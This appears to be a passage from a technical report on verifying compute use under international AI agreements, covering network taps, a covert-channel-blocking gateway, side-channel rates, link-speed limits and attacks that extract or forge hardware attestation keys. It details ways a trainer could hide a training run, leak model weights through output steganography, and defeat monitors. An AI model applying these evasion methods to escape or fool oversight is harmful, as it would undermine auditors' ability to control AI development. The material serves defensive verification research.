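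Trade secrets are a harder problem. The same report predicts intense resistance to mutual inspection, because inspectors might learn secrets that give foundries such as TSMC and designers such as NVIDIA part of their lead. The companies' home governments may also see disclosure as a military risk.

Flashbots suggests giving a small committee access to the confidential files. Its members would confirm publicly that the layout follows from the published list of gates, and that images of a finished chip match the layout. If every member had to agree, one honest member could block a false statement. But the foundry would choose who sees its files, and it might not allow detailed images.

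Companies could also share what they learn about Trojans without sharing their designs. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) examines federated learning, in which each company trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal something about the data. Using an older manufacturing process, whose secrets are worth less, would be simpler. Flashbots thought some foundries might open their 28-nanometre design kits within two years if demand was high enough. That would suit a separate hashing chip, but a leading SmartNIC would still need a newer process.

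### A factory and inspectors that rivals would accept

A state that distrusts foreign factories usually tries to secure one of its own. *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, July 2026) reports the end of a US defence programme that funded test chips on Intel's advanced 18A process. Intel is now ready to make sensitive chips for defence customers in the United States. This may reassure American auditors, but Chinese auditors would have little reason to trust a factory that serves the American military.

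The alternative is joint inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few sites to cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that inspectors could use cameras and interview employees. These methods could reveal unauthorised production or an unexplained change in procedure, but they are less likely to reveal a change to the layout file unless inspectors can compare the file with an approved design.

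Flashbots would assign chips to inspectors at random, then assign the chips that pass to buyers at random. Inspectors would come from different countries and kinds of institution, and some chips would go to a second inspector to catch careless or dishonest work. For the cluster described earlier, random delivery could make it much harder for the trainer to get the 500 altered cards it wanted. If a factory secretly altered 1,000 of the 100,000 cards it produced, a trainer that bought 2,000 would receive only 20 altered ones on average. To supply 500, the factory would have to alter about 25,000 cards, leaving 24,500 with other buyers who might examine them. Random delivery does not provide this protection if every card contains the same Trojan.

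Random checks also help the auditor more than the trainer, because a trainer usually needs hundreds of false cards to hide a large job, while a single malicious card might be enough to steal the trainer's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* says there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so a clean result for one card cannot rule out a backdoor in another. The trainer would need another protection, such as checking everything the card sends to the auditor.

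Experience with nuclear weapons partly supports both sides of the argument. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. But that preparation includes developing a secure and affordable way to verify hardware, which the programme has yet to provide. MIRI is more pessimistic, reporting that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. That record is strong evidence against a jointly trusted SmartNIC and weaker evidence against a separate hashing chip, although a chip with 500 hashing circuits and 400-gigabit connections may already be too complex.

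## The view that no chip should need both sides' trust

In MIRI's system overview, Cankaya proposes a design in which no chip needs both sides' trust. An inspector who finds no Trojan in an advanced chip may have missed one, so Cankaya advises each side to distrust every chip that it did not fabricate and assemble at home, even after an inspection. Each side would use its own devices to watch the other side's, and the only parts both would have to trust are optical.

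Those parts are simple enough to inspect. The most basic splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It has no circuits that could hide a Trojan. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory. A second part, the data diode, lets light through in only one direction.

On this view, an attested SmartNIC is just another piece of the trainer's equipment. The auditor would instead rely on a network tap that it owns, as in Tier 1 of the June 2026 protocol. Much of the published case for this view comes from one researcher, Cankaya, who also led the design of a gateway for outside traffic and wrote cost estimates for taps and a survey of ways to bypass them.

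### A gateway that both sides can watch

The gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* handles all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop a trainer from secretly sending out the results of hidden work. Hashing alone would not achieve this, because a sender can also hide messages in packet headers, in the timing of packets and in the light itself. The gateway works as follows:

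1. **The two sides make random numbers together.** Each supplies a device that picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them, a procedure called a coin-flip protocol. If the trainer's number is 1010 and the auditor's is 0110, the result is 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can steer the result, because it had to commit before seeing the other's number.
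2. **The gateway rewrites packet headers.** The sender can choose some header fields freely, such as the port number that helps identify a connection. With 28,232 port numbers to choose from, it could hide almost 15 bits in each new connection. The gateway replaces such fields with the shared random numbers, and both sides check that it used the right ones.
3. **The gateway controls timing.** It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry no message.
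4. **The auditor's device hashes the contents.** It sends out the hashes without timestamps, whose last digits could hide information. Each side notes for itself when the hashes arrive.
5. **A splitter gives the trainer a copy.** The trainer recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and checks that the device is sending nothing else.
6. **The trainer's device forwards the hashes.** It converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything hidden in the original light. A second splitter returns a copy to the auditor's device, which checks that the trainer changed nothing.

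The auditor can later pick any hash and require the trainer to produce the matching data. A secure facility checks the data, so the auditor never sees it directly. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

### When one side's device is malicious

The gateway's checks cover several kinds of misbehaviour:

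| Malicious device | What it might do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's hashing device | Hide the trainer's secrets in false hashes | The trainer recomputes the hashes |
| Auditor's hashing device | Send signals through the timing or wavelength of its light | The trainer's device sends the hashes afresh |
| Trainer's forwarding device | Change or drop hashes | The auditor's device compares the copy with what it sent |
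| Either side's number generator | Pick numbers that carry a message | The other side's number makes the result unpredictable |
| Header-rewriting device | Leave a hidden message in place | Both sides compare the headers with the agreed numbers |

A device can also leak information by failing on purpose, since the failure conveys one bit. MIRI suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults they will accept before investigating.

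These checks protect the trainer from the auditor's hashing device but do much less to protect the auditor from a supply-chain attack on that device. Suppose the trainer's government alters the device before the auditor installs it. When server 1 sends 4, the device publishes the hash of a message containing 2.5. The trainer recomputes the hash and discovers the error, but has no reason to report it. The forwarding device passes the false hash on unchanged, so the auditor's comparison succeeds.

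Owning the tap still helps the auditor, who chooses the supplier, can keep the purchase secret, and needs a much simpler device than a SmartNIC. However, the auditor has to secure the tap's supply chain by other means.

#### What can still leave through the gateway

The gateway's designers expect the largest remaining leak to be in the text that AI models produce for customers. A model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, so a trainer could hide a message in its choices. An auditor can rerun the model to check those choices, but if the rerun is not exact, the auditor has to tolerate small differences. The designers estimate that a trainer could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word).

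A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the 16,000 GPUs in the earlier example could leak the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights in about 23 days. These are worst cases in which every GPU serves customers at full speed and the trainer controls every output. Exact replay would close the leak, and it requires the same kind of repeatability as the June 2026 protocol.

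Faked hardware failures would carry much less information, about 1,000 bits a day in the larger data centre. The gateway does not limit incoming hidden messages, because customers can send any text they like.

Even a perfect gateway would only make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, and would not show the auditor the training run. Keeping the model inside may be enough if the trainer has no use for it there, but a few pages of research findings would be much easier to smuggle out than the model that produced them.

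### Several devices from separate supply chains

MIRI recommends protecting the auditor by building each tap from several minimal devices with separate supply chains. The devices all hash the same traffic, and the auditor compares the results.

Suppose there are three devices, and an adversary has a 5% chance of having compromised each one, independently of the others. If the auditor accepts a hash only when all three agree, a false record requires all three to be compromised:

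0.05³ = 0.0125%

If the auditor accepts the majority's answer, two are enough:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

Requiring all three devices to agree protects better against false records, but it lets any one of them stop the record. The chance that at least one of the three is compromised is about 14%. The auditor therefore needs a way to investigate disagreements without halting the data centre each time.

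With a 1% chance of dishonest devices and 1,000 sampled steps, the overall risk calculated earlier was about 1%. Using the lower figure of 0.0125% for that chance would reduce the overall risk to about 0.017%.

However, the calculation assumes that the devices fail independently. Add a 1% chance that a shared cause compromises all three at once, and most of the benefit disappears:

| The auditor accepts a hash if | Independent failures only | With a 1% shared cause |
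|---|---|---|
| All three devices agree | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| At least two agree | 0.725% | 1.72% |

A fourth device would hardly help, because the shared cause would still contribute 1%. Possible shared causes include design software that all the makers use, a common piece of circuit code, and an intelligence agency with access to several suppliers. The percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that an auditor should spend more effort on making the devices different than on adding more.

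The receiver that turns light into data could be another shared point of failure. Giving each device its own receiver means dividing the light three ways. nacicankaya estimates in a research note that if a tap takes 10% of the light from a 400-gigabit link, the signal is at best about 1.9 times as strong as a sensitive, purpose-built receiver needs. A third of that would be too weak, so the tap would need amplifiers or an even more sensitive type of receiver. Using one receiver for all three devices would avoid this problem, but an adversary who compromised it could deceive all three.

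#### A working example from cryptography

Engineers have already used redundancy to protect cryptographic keys from compromised chips. *A Touch of Evil* (2017), by Vasilios Mavroudis and colleagues, describes Myst, a security device built from more than a hundred off-the-shelf cryptographic chips. Myst divides a secret key among a group of chips, which can sign or decrypt together without any of them ever holding the whole key. The key stays secret as long as at least one chip in the group is honest.

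Myst shows that a useful device can tolerate malicious components, although its device signs short messages, which takes far less computation than hashing 50 gigabytes a second. The method might also protect the key that certifies network cards. If chips from several suppliers each held a share of the key, an adversary would have to compromise all of them to steal it and certify fake cards.

#### Checking the evidence

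MIRI's overview applies the same principle to the facility that checks the trainer's data. The facility would contain three small computer clusters, one trusted by the trainer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Splitters would give all three clusters the same input, and a verdict would leave the facility only if the clusters agreed.

Rerunning AI calculations requires fast chips, which the auditor may be unable to make. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small, trusted device send the inputs to an untrusted AI chip without the trainer's claimed result, then compare that result with the chip's output. A compromised chip can't simply return the claimed result, because it never receives it. It might still produce a matching result if its designer knew in advance how the trainer would falsify the calculation.

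The zero-knowledge proofs in the June 2026 protocol would make this facility unnecessary. MIRI's overview treats such proofs as a replacement for it if they become efficient enough.

### Traffic between training servers

To replace the SmartNIC's record, the auditor needs taps inside the data centre as well as at its edge. nacicankaya estimates what they would cost:

| Links with taps | What the taps would see | Cost as a share of the data centre's |
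|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | Requests, results and management traffic | Under 0.01% |
| To storage | Training data, weights and saved models | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Between AI servers, where optical | Gradients and other tensors | About 0.2–1.5% |

The estimates cover equipment but not guards. Taps at the edge are cheap because the traffic there is light. A unit of 32 servers with 256 GPUs, all answering customers' requests, would send out only about 0.8 gigabits per second. By contrast, the links between such units can carry over 200 terabits per second during training.

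For those links, the note proposes random sampling. A splitter on every link diverts a little of the light to an optical switch, which connects one link at a time to a hashing device. The trainer doesn't know which link will be connected next. Recording about 0.01% of the traffic would cost around $25,000 per unit, compared with about $12 million for the unit itself. The 2,000-server cluster in the earlier example would need 63 of these samplers, which would cost about $1.6 million in total.

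Sampling could reveal a large hidden job, as it could with a card that hashes only part of its traffic. The job on 500 servers would span at least 16 units, so in an ordinary training run its gradients would cross the tapped links. But a 0.01% sample would almost certainly miss a single altered message, and it could not provide the complete record of each step that the June 2026 protocol calls for.

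The trainer would label each transfer with its job, layer and training step so that the auditor could match a sample to the declared work. The auditor would not need to trust the labels, because replaying the declared step would not reproduce the sampled data if a label were false.

#### Where taps cannot see

Like network cards, taps miss traffic that never leaves a server. The gap is growing because makers now connect many more chips with copper cables inside a rack. A splitter works only on light, so a copper tap would have to read the electrical signal and resend it. nacicankaya expects this to require help from the makers of switches or signal-boosting chips, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

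The amount of training that could go unseen depends on the size of the connected group. At the speed assumed earlier, 4×10^14 operations per second per chip, a hidden job confined to one 256-GPU unit would take about three years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in a single pod. At the same speed, 9,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 32 days without sending any traffic past a tap outside the pod.

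Supply is another obstacle. The research note estimates that covering the links between units worldwide would take about 390,000 optical switches, but cites a forecast of just over 50,000 a year by 2029. It therefore recommends starting with taps on outside links, then adding storage links and finally the links between AI servers. That order leaves the traffic most useful for checking training until last. SmartNICs have an advantage here because they are already on those links.

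### Whether a tap can hash fast enough

Tests by the engineering company Amodo Design support hashing on a separate device, with some reservations. Its paper *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a server with a 32-core processor that kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer but fell behind on shorter ones. A BlueField-3 card reached only about 162 gigabits per second with its encryption circuits, and its processor cores were also too slow for the full link.

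However, the algorithms that kept up at 1,500 bytes all use a secret key, which is a problem when the two sides distrust each other. The trainer needs the key so that it can recompute the tap's hashes and check that they leak nothing. But anyone who knows the key for AES-GMAC, one of these algorithms, can construct different data with the same hash. The trainer could then present false data that matched the record.

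An ordinary hash function avoids this. Amodo Design tested one, BLAKE3, which kept up with the link only when packets were 9,000 bytes long. AI data centres often use packets of that size, so the result is still promising, but a trainer could send shorter ones to overload the tap. Using a server for every link would also take up a lot of space.

An FPGA, the configurable chip used in *TNIC*, would be smaller. nacicankaya calculates from published circuit designs that twelve hashing circuits could handle about 410 gigabits per second while using 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. These circuits would use SHA-3, so the June 2026 protocol would have to switch from SHA-256, or equally fast SHA-256 circuits would be needed. Amodo had not yet tested an FPGA, and considers traffic on the newest links, which run at 1.6 terabits per second, difficult to hash with current hardware.

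#### The FPGA's own supply chain

The gateway's designers argue that FPGAs are harder to sabotage than other chips because the manufacturer does not know what circuit the buyer will load. A Trojan that changes one particular hash needs to find the hashing circuit, which does not exist until after the chip has left the factory. The maker of a German network card for classified information already relies on this idea, loading the circuit design in a secure facility after the chip is made.

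The argument is weaker for a standard tap. The gateway's specification would be public, so an attacker could work out what the circuit was likely to look like. An auditor could arrange the circuit differently on each chip, but some parts of an FPGA stay in the same place, including the connections through which data enters. A Trojan there could alter the traffic before it reached the hashing circuit.

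The optical receiver is also difficult to secure. MIRI's overview acknowledges that even one country's security agencies would need years and expensive infrastructure to secure the supply chain of the receiver's processor. That conflicts with the overview's aim of deploying taps within weeks or months. An auditor in a hurry would probably have to use commercial receivers and rely on the fact that they come from different suppliers.

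### Guarding the cables and the building

A tap records only the cable it sits on, so the auditor must know that no other route exists. MIRI proposes continuously monitoring the building's perimeter, the taps' cables, the people who enter, and the equipment they touch. Inspectors would also check randomly chosen optical parts. The taps need guarding from the factory onwards, because someone could replace them in transit.

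This makes the auditor depend on guards and inspectors, whom a government might bribe or threaten. Cankaya suggests using teams drawn from different countries and organisations, with team members watching one another. An auditor who relied on SmartNICs would also need to check the cabling, but not to protect a separate set of devices inside the trainer's building.

Guards cannot see every way of sending data around a tap. Electronics give off radio waves, and hidden devices can communicate through sound or power cables. Such routes are called side channels. In April 2026, nacicankaya considered the risk negligible with basic defences, citing a radio channel of about 1,000 bits per second. A month later, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reported much higher rates:

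| Route | Rate | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure and radio jamming |
| Ultrasound through air | 800,000 bits per second over 0.7 m | Metal sheets and sound sensors |
| Vibration through steel | 17 million bits per second through 6 cm | Gaps between racks and soft mounts |
| Power cables | Several million bits per second | Filters and electrical noise |
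| Cooling water | Hundreds of thousands of bits per second (estimated) | Letting the water fall through air inside a tank |

Except for the radio channel, these rates assume purpose-built hardware, which inspectors might find.

#### Aiming for a slow leak

Cankaya does not try to block side channels completely. The target is a few thousand bits per second, based on a standard formula for the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

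C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is signal strength divided by noise strength. For a radio channel one gigahertz wide, keeping C below 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. An enclosure weakens the signal, and a jammer adds noise. The auditor's sensor can subtract the jammer's noise because the auditor knows its pattern, so a trainer that raises its signal risks detection.

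At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights out of the building would take more than three years. But the same rate would carry about 100 words of text per second. The target is therefore better suited to keeping a hidden model inside than to stopping anyone from using its answers.

MIRI estimates that the equipment for these defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Power filters are the least certain part of the estimate. Commercial filters let low frequencies through, so the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could together leak 0.6 to 4.3 million bits per second until the auditor adds noise. The assessment is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has tested a complete set of defences against a determined attacker.

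### Limiting the speed of the links

An auditor could make the links between servers too slow for large-scale training instead of recording traffic. This would suit servers that the trainer has declared for inference, which need to exchange much less data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, below the paper's proposed limit of one megabyte per second.

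They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each server trains alone for many steps before combining its results with the others'. With 500 steps between exchanges, it cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second, so the monitor detected them.

A fixed limit would slow such exchanges. Suppose the hidden job on 500 servers trained a model with 30 billion weights, small enough for each server to hold a copy. Sending one full update at two bytes per weight would take about 17 hours at one megabyte per second, which allows about 130 exchanges in 90 days. But if the trainer could compress the updates a hundredfold, it could make about 13,000. The limit's usefulness therefore depends on how well training methods with little communication work for large models, and a test with four GPUs cannot show that.

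In this prototype, software on the trainer's own servers measures the traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a trainer could easily falsify the reports. A separate limiter on the cable would be more trustworthy. The auditor could place three in a row, each from a different supplier. The slowest would set the speed, so a compromised limiter could not raise it above the limit set by an uncompromised one, and nobody would have to compare their outputs. The trainer could encrypt all traffic passing through them, but a malicious limiter could still block the link.

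The auditor would also have to allow exceptions for loading models onto the servers, because Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days to load at one megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that models could first go to a server the auditor trusts, which would check them and then send them on at full speed. Side channels also matter, because researchers have sent data through solid steel at more than one megabyte (8 million bits) per second.

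Some kinds of training might still fit within the limit. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the computation is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or methods that update only a small share of the weights. An auditor also cannot impose the limit on servers used for a declared training run, because they need their full network speed, so those servers would still need taps or attested cards.

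## Whether a card's keys and firmware withstand the party that owns it

A trainer keeps its network cards in its own building for years. It can open them, control all the software on the servers around them, and buy spare cards of the same model to practise on. Supporters of attested cards need the device key and firmware to withstand attacks by at least most trainers, while MIRI's design assumes that they will not. Open chip designs do not guarantee this protection, because a skilled owner may be able to break into a chip even if the factory followed an approved design exactly.

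A program with a copy of a card's key can imitate the card, so extracting the key would be enough for the owner even if it destroyed the card. The program could answer the auditor while an unlisted card carried the traffic.

If the auditor accepts any card with a valid certificate, the trainer can use one stolen key to imitate every card in a cluster. If the auditor instead lists every card individually, the trainer can use each key to imitate only one card. Hiding the job on 500 servers described earlier would then take 500 keys, or 4,000 if each GPU has its own card. The security of the scheme therefore depends on how much it costs to extract each key, as well as whether extraction is possible.

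### Physical attacks on server processors

The best evidence comes from server processors, which offer similar attestation. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas whose memory the processor encrypts to keep out the server's operator. The processor also signs reports on the software running inside them.

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that involve connecting a small device to a server's memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and used them to sign false reports. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. They also recovered the signing keys of a program running in a protected area on AMD servers, but not the processor's attestation key.

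An earlier attack, WireTap, had already extracted Intel signing keys from servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and *TEE.fail* about 15. If extracting a network card's key also took 15 minutes, one person could extract 500 keys in 125 hours and 4,000 in 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks.

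The third attack, Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than €50. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the attack defeats both Intel's and AMD's protections and leaves no trace. According to SecurityWeek, the device worked only with DDR4, but the researchers expected a more advanced one could attack the newer DDR5. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) confirmed this a year later in *DDRop*, using parts that cost $159, excluding research and assembly. The attacker needs one brief visit to fit the device and can do the rest in software.

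| Attack | Servers affected | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Attestation keys | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; other programs' keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |
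| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Interference with protected areas; false attestation on TDX | $159 |

*DDRop* describes an attack in which a genuine Intel processor signs a false measurement, so the attacker's software passes for an approved program without the attacker needing the attestation key. A card with the same weakness would misreport its firmware even though its key stayed secret, so an auditor looking for signs of a copied key would find none.

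#### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks, which fall outside their threat models. In a statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it would not list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A later Intel notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected products without changing that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

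Intel pointed to an optional memory-protection mode on newer Xeons that offers some extra defence against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would not stop an attacker from forging a report about its own software. AMD sometimes goes further than its threat model requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access to exploit.

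The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who can expect the cloud company to guard its servers. It helps an auditor much less, because the trainer guards the servers. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes using TEEs to check proprietary software, reaches the same conclusion about its own design. A party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to the machine that attests, even though the makers' formal guarantees allow it.

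Blockchain networks had relied on TEEs much as an auditor would, letting strangers join if their servers produced a valid attestation. According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

### Extracting a root secret with software

A key that never enters the server's main memory is safer from these devices, but it may still be vulnerable. AMD's processors hold a root secret in fuses, tiny parts of the chip that the factory sets permanently. A small security processor inside the chip derives the attestation key from this secret and from the version of the firmware. In slightly simplified form, the derivation is:

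S₂₅₅ = root secret

Sᵥ₋₁ = H(Sᵥ)

Here v is the firmware's security version, H is a hash function, and Sᵥ is the secret from which version v gets its key. Firmware at version 10 receives S₁₀ and can hash it to get S₉, but it cannot reverse the hash to get S₁₁. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as a newer version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from an EPYC Milan processor, which is from the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with that secret can compute the key for every firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released. The attack requires control of the server's software and the ability to replace its stored firmware, both of which a trainer has. It does not require opening the server, so an attacker could automate it across many machines.

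AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. That disclosure gave no technical details, and Shen and Qin built what they describe as the first working exploit. A flaw that looks harmless when a trainer installs its cards could therefore become useful to the trainer several years later. An auditor who signed the record at regular intervals, as suggested earlier, would at least prevent the trainer from using a later exploit to change the parts already signed.

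Milan is an older product, and Shen and Qin do not claim that their attack works on later generations. But other researchers have forged AMD's attestation reports by different methods. *Mior* (September 2026) describes an attack that lets the server's operator do this with software alone. Intel has had comparable failures, including the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that let software extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

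### What applies to a network card

Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the memory attacks exposed Intel's keys because SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory. A SmartNIC could instead keep its device key inside the chip, where the same attack on the server's memory would not reveal it. NVIDIA says that the root of trust may be inside the device or external to it. An external one would give the trainer an exposed connection to attack, so an auditor should ask which arrangement each card model uses.

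Protecting the key is not enough if the hashing program runs from memory outside the chip. On a BlueField card, a traffic record might sit in that memory before the card signs it, so someone who could change the memory could make a genuine card sign a false hash. The researchers attacked servers with removable memory modules. Their devices would not fit a card directly, because card makers usually solder the memory to the board. Soldering makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. A hashing circuit that kept the record inside the chip until it was signed would be safer.

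The AMD result applies more closely to network cards, whose root of trust typically has a similar structure. Shen and Qin's exploit would not work on an NVIDIA card, but it shows that a root of trust built this way can fail even when nobody touches the hardware.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running programs without protection. They did not have to break the GPU's key, because the GPU's attestation shows only that a genuine device exists. The link between the GPU and a particular server depended on the Intel attestation, which they had already broken. A trainer could similarly present an accurate record from a card in one server as evidence about another server. The auditor therefore needs its own evidence of which card is connected to which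 cable.

### Flaws in network equipment

In May 2019, Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw in Cisco's Trust Anchor module, the root of trust in many of Cisco's routers, switches and firewalls. An attacker with administrator access could alter the module so that the device booted modified software undetected. The change survived restarts and could block later updates to the module. More than a hundred products were vulnerable, but Cisco said it knew of no malicious use.

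The module relied on an FPGA, which loads its circuit design each time it starts, and the attacker could change that design. Cards like *TNIC* and many proposed network taps also use FPGAs. Their builders would have to make sure the chip rejects an altered design, or the trainer could replace the hashing circuit with one that reports false hashes.

In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that someone with local access could use the management interfaces of BlueField and ConnectX cards to change their configuration without authorisation. It released new firmware to fix this. The need for local access limits the danger for most customers, but a trainer always has local access to its own cards.

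These cases differ in how far an update can help:

| Flaw | Where it lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| BlueField and ConnectX management interfaces | Firmware | Ordinary update |
| Cisco's Trust Anchor | A hardware component that Cisco can reprogram | Reprogramming, in most cases on site |
| Root secret in AMD's Milan processors | Permanent boot code and fuse circuits | New chips |
| Memory attacks on Intel and AMD servers | Memory encryption inside the processor | New chips |

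Attestation works well against flaws in ordinary firmware because the auditor can refuse any card that does not report the corrected version. It works less well if, before installing the update, the trainer extracted a key that still works afterward, since a program with that key can report any version. AMD's chain of secrets was meant to prevent this.

Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. If a SmartNIC's silicon had a flaw that updates likewise couldn't fix, the auditor would have to reject every card of that model or keep accepting records that the trainer might have forged. Replacing network cards would at least be easier than replacing AI chips.

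### What defences can achieve

A defence against a trainer that steals one card's key may offer no protection against someone who controls the maker's certifying key, because that person can create new card identities at will.

| Defence | Against a key extracted from one card | If someone controls the maker's certifying key |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Helps after somebody discovers the theft | Not on its own |
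| Short-lived certificates | Help if the root secret is still safe | No |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Helps against physical attacks | No |
| Guarded site | Helps if the guards are independent of the trainer | No |
| Location check by timing | Hardly | No |
| Auditor's certificate for the card's own public key | No | Yes, if nobody has copied the card's private key |

#### Revoking keys and letting them expire

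Revocation adds a stolen key to a list of keys that auditors reject. It works only if somebody notices the theft, and a trainer that extracts a key in private has no reason to mention it. The list also takes time to reach everyone. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes the Secret Network, a blockchain that remained vulnerable to two Intel flaws after they were disclosed on August 9, 2022. The network stopped registering new machines 57 days later, on October 5. Such a delay would cover most of a 90-day training run.

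Sakurai would let an organisation revoke its own approval of a machine without waiting for the chip's maker. An auditor could do the same for network cards. This would be especially useful if the maker answered to the trainer's government and was slow to act.

Revoking individual keys will not stop someone who controls the maker's certifying key. Revoking the maker's certificate would, but it would also invalidate every honest card, so an auditor would need a second way to recognise those cards to continue the audit.

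Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key even if no one discovers the theft. If each signing key expired after a day, a trainer that could extract only the current key would have to repeat the work daily. Hiding the 500-server job for 90 days would then take 45,000 extractions instead of 500. At 15 minutes each, the work would grow from 125 hours to 11,250. But the trainer could avoid the repeated extractions by extracting the secret from which the card makes its daily keys, as Shen and Qin did with AMD's processor.

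One proposal is to derive the key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Altered firmware would then produce a different key, even if it carried the maker's signature and an approved version number. This would help if someone stole the maker's firmware-signing key, but not if they stole the certifying key, because they could then certify the altered firmware's new key. It would also make updates less convenient, since two releases with the same version number would have different keys.

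#### Enclosures and guarded buildings

An enclosure that records any opening could reveal a physical attack that would otherwise leave no trace. Some proposed enclosures would destroy the chip when they detect tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that designing and testing one version of a secure processor with such protection could take under two years, after which trainers could add it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems. O'Gara and colleagues say the protection may need to withstand attacks by states.

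Network cards would be awkward to enclose because they need cables and cooling, and technicians have to replace faulty ones. If every repair breaks a seal, a trainer who tampers with a card can blame the broken seal on a repair. An enclosure that destroys the card when it detects tampering would make false alarms expensive. Enclosures also don't protect against attacks through software, such as the one on AMD's root secret.

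Guards can prevent physical attacks that an enclosure would only reveal. According to the Ritual engineer's review, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. A stranger would struggle to attach a device to a server there. However, the guards work for the data centre's operator, so they would not protect the cards from a trainer that operates the data centre itself.

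*Attestable Audit* would place the attesting machine with a neutral host, such as a cloud company. Many AI developers already rent their servers from cloud companies, which control the network cards. This makes it harder for the developer to extract keys, provided the cloud company has no stake in the result. It does not help when a cloud company trains its own models, and it is weak against a state that can compel the company to cooperate in secret. The US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the Ritual engineer's review. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient from telling anyone. They are a precedent for compelled secrecy, though they do not order companies to tamper with equipment.

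The auditor could instead post its own inspectors to guard the cards, but that would give up one of the card's advantages over a network tap. For a treaty between rivals, the evidence from server processors suggests that cards would need guarding as closely as taps. A regulator overseeing a company might reasonably settle for seals and surprise inspections, because a company has more to fear than a state from being caught with a device attached to its cards.

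#### Tying a key to a place or an owner

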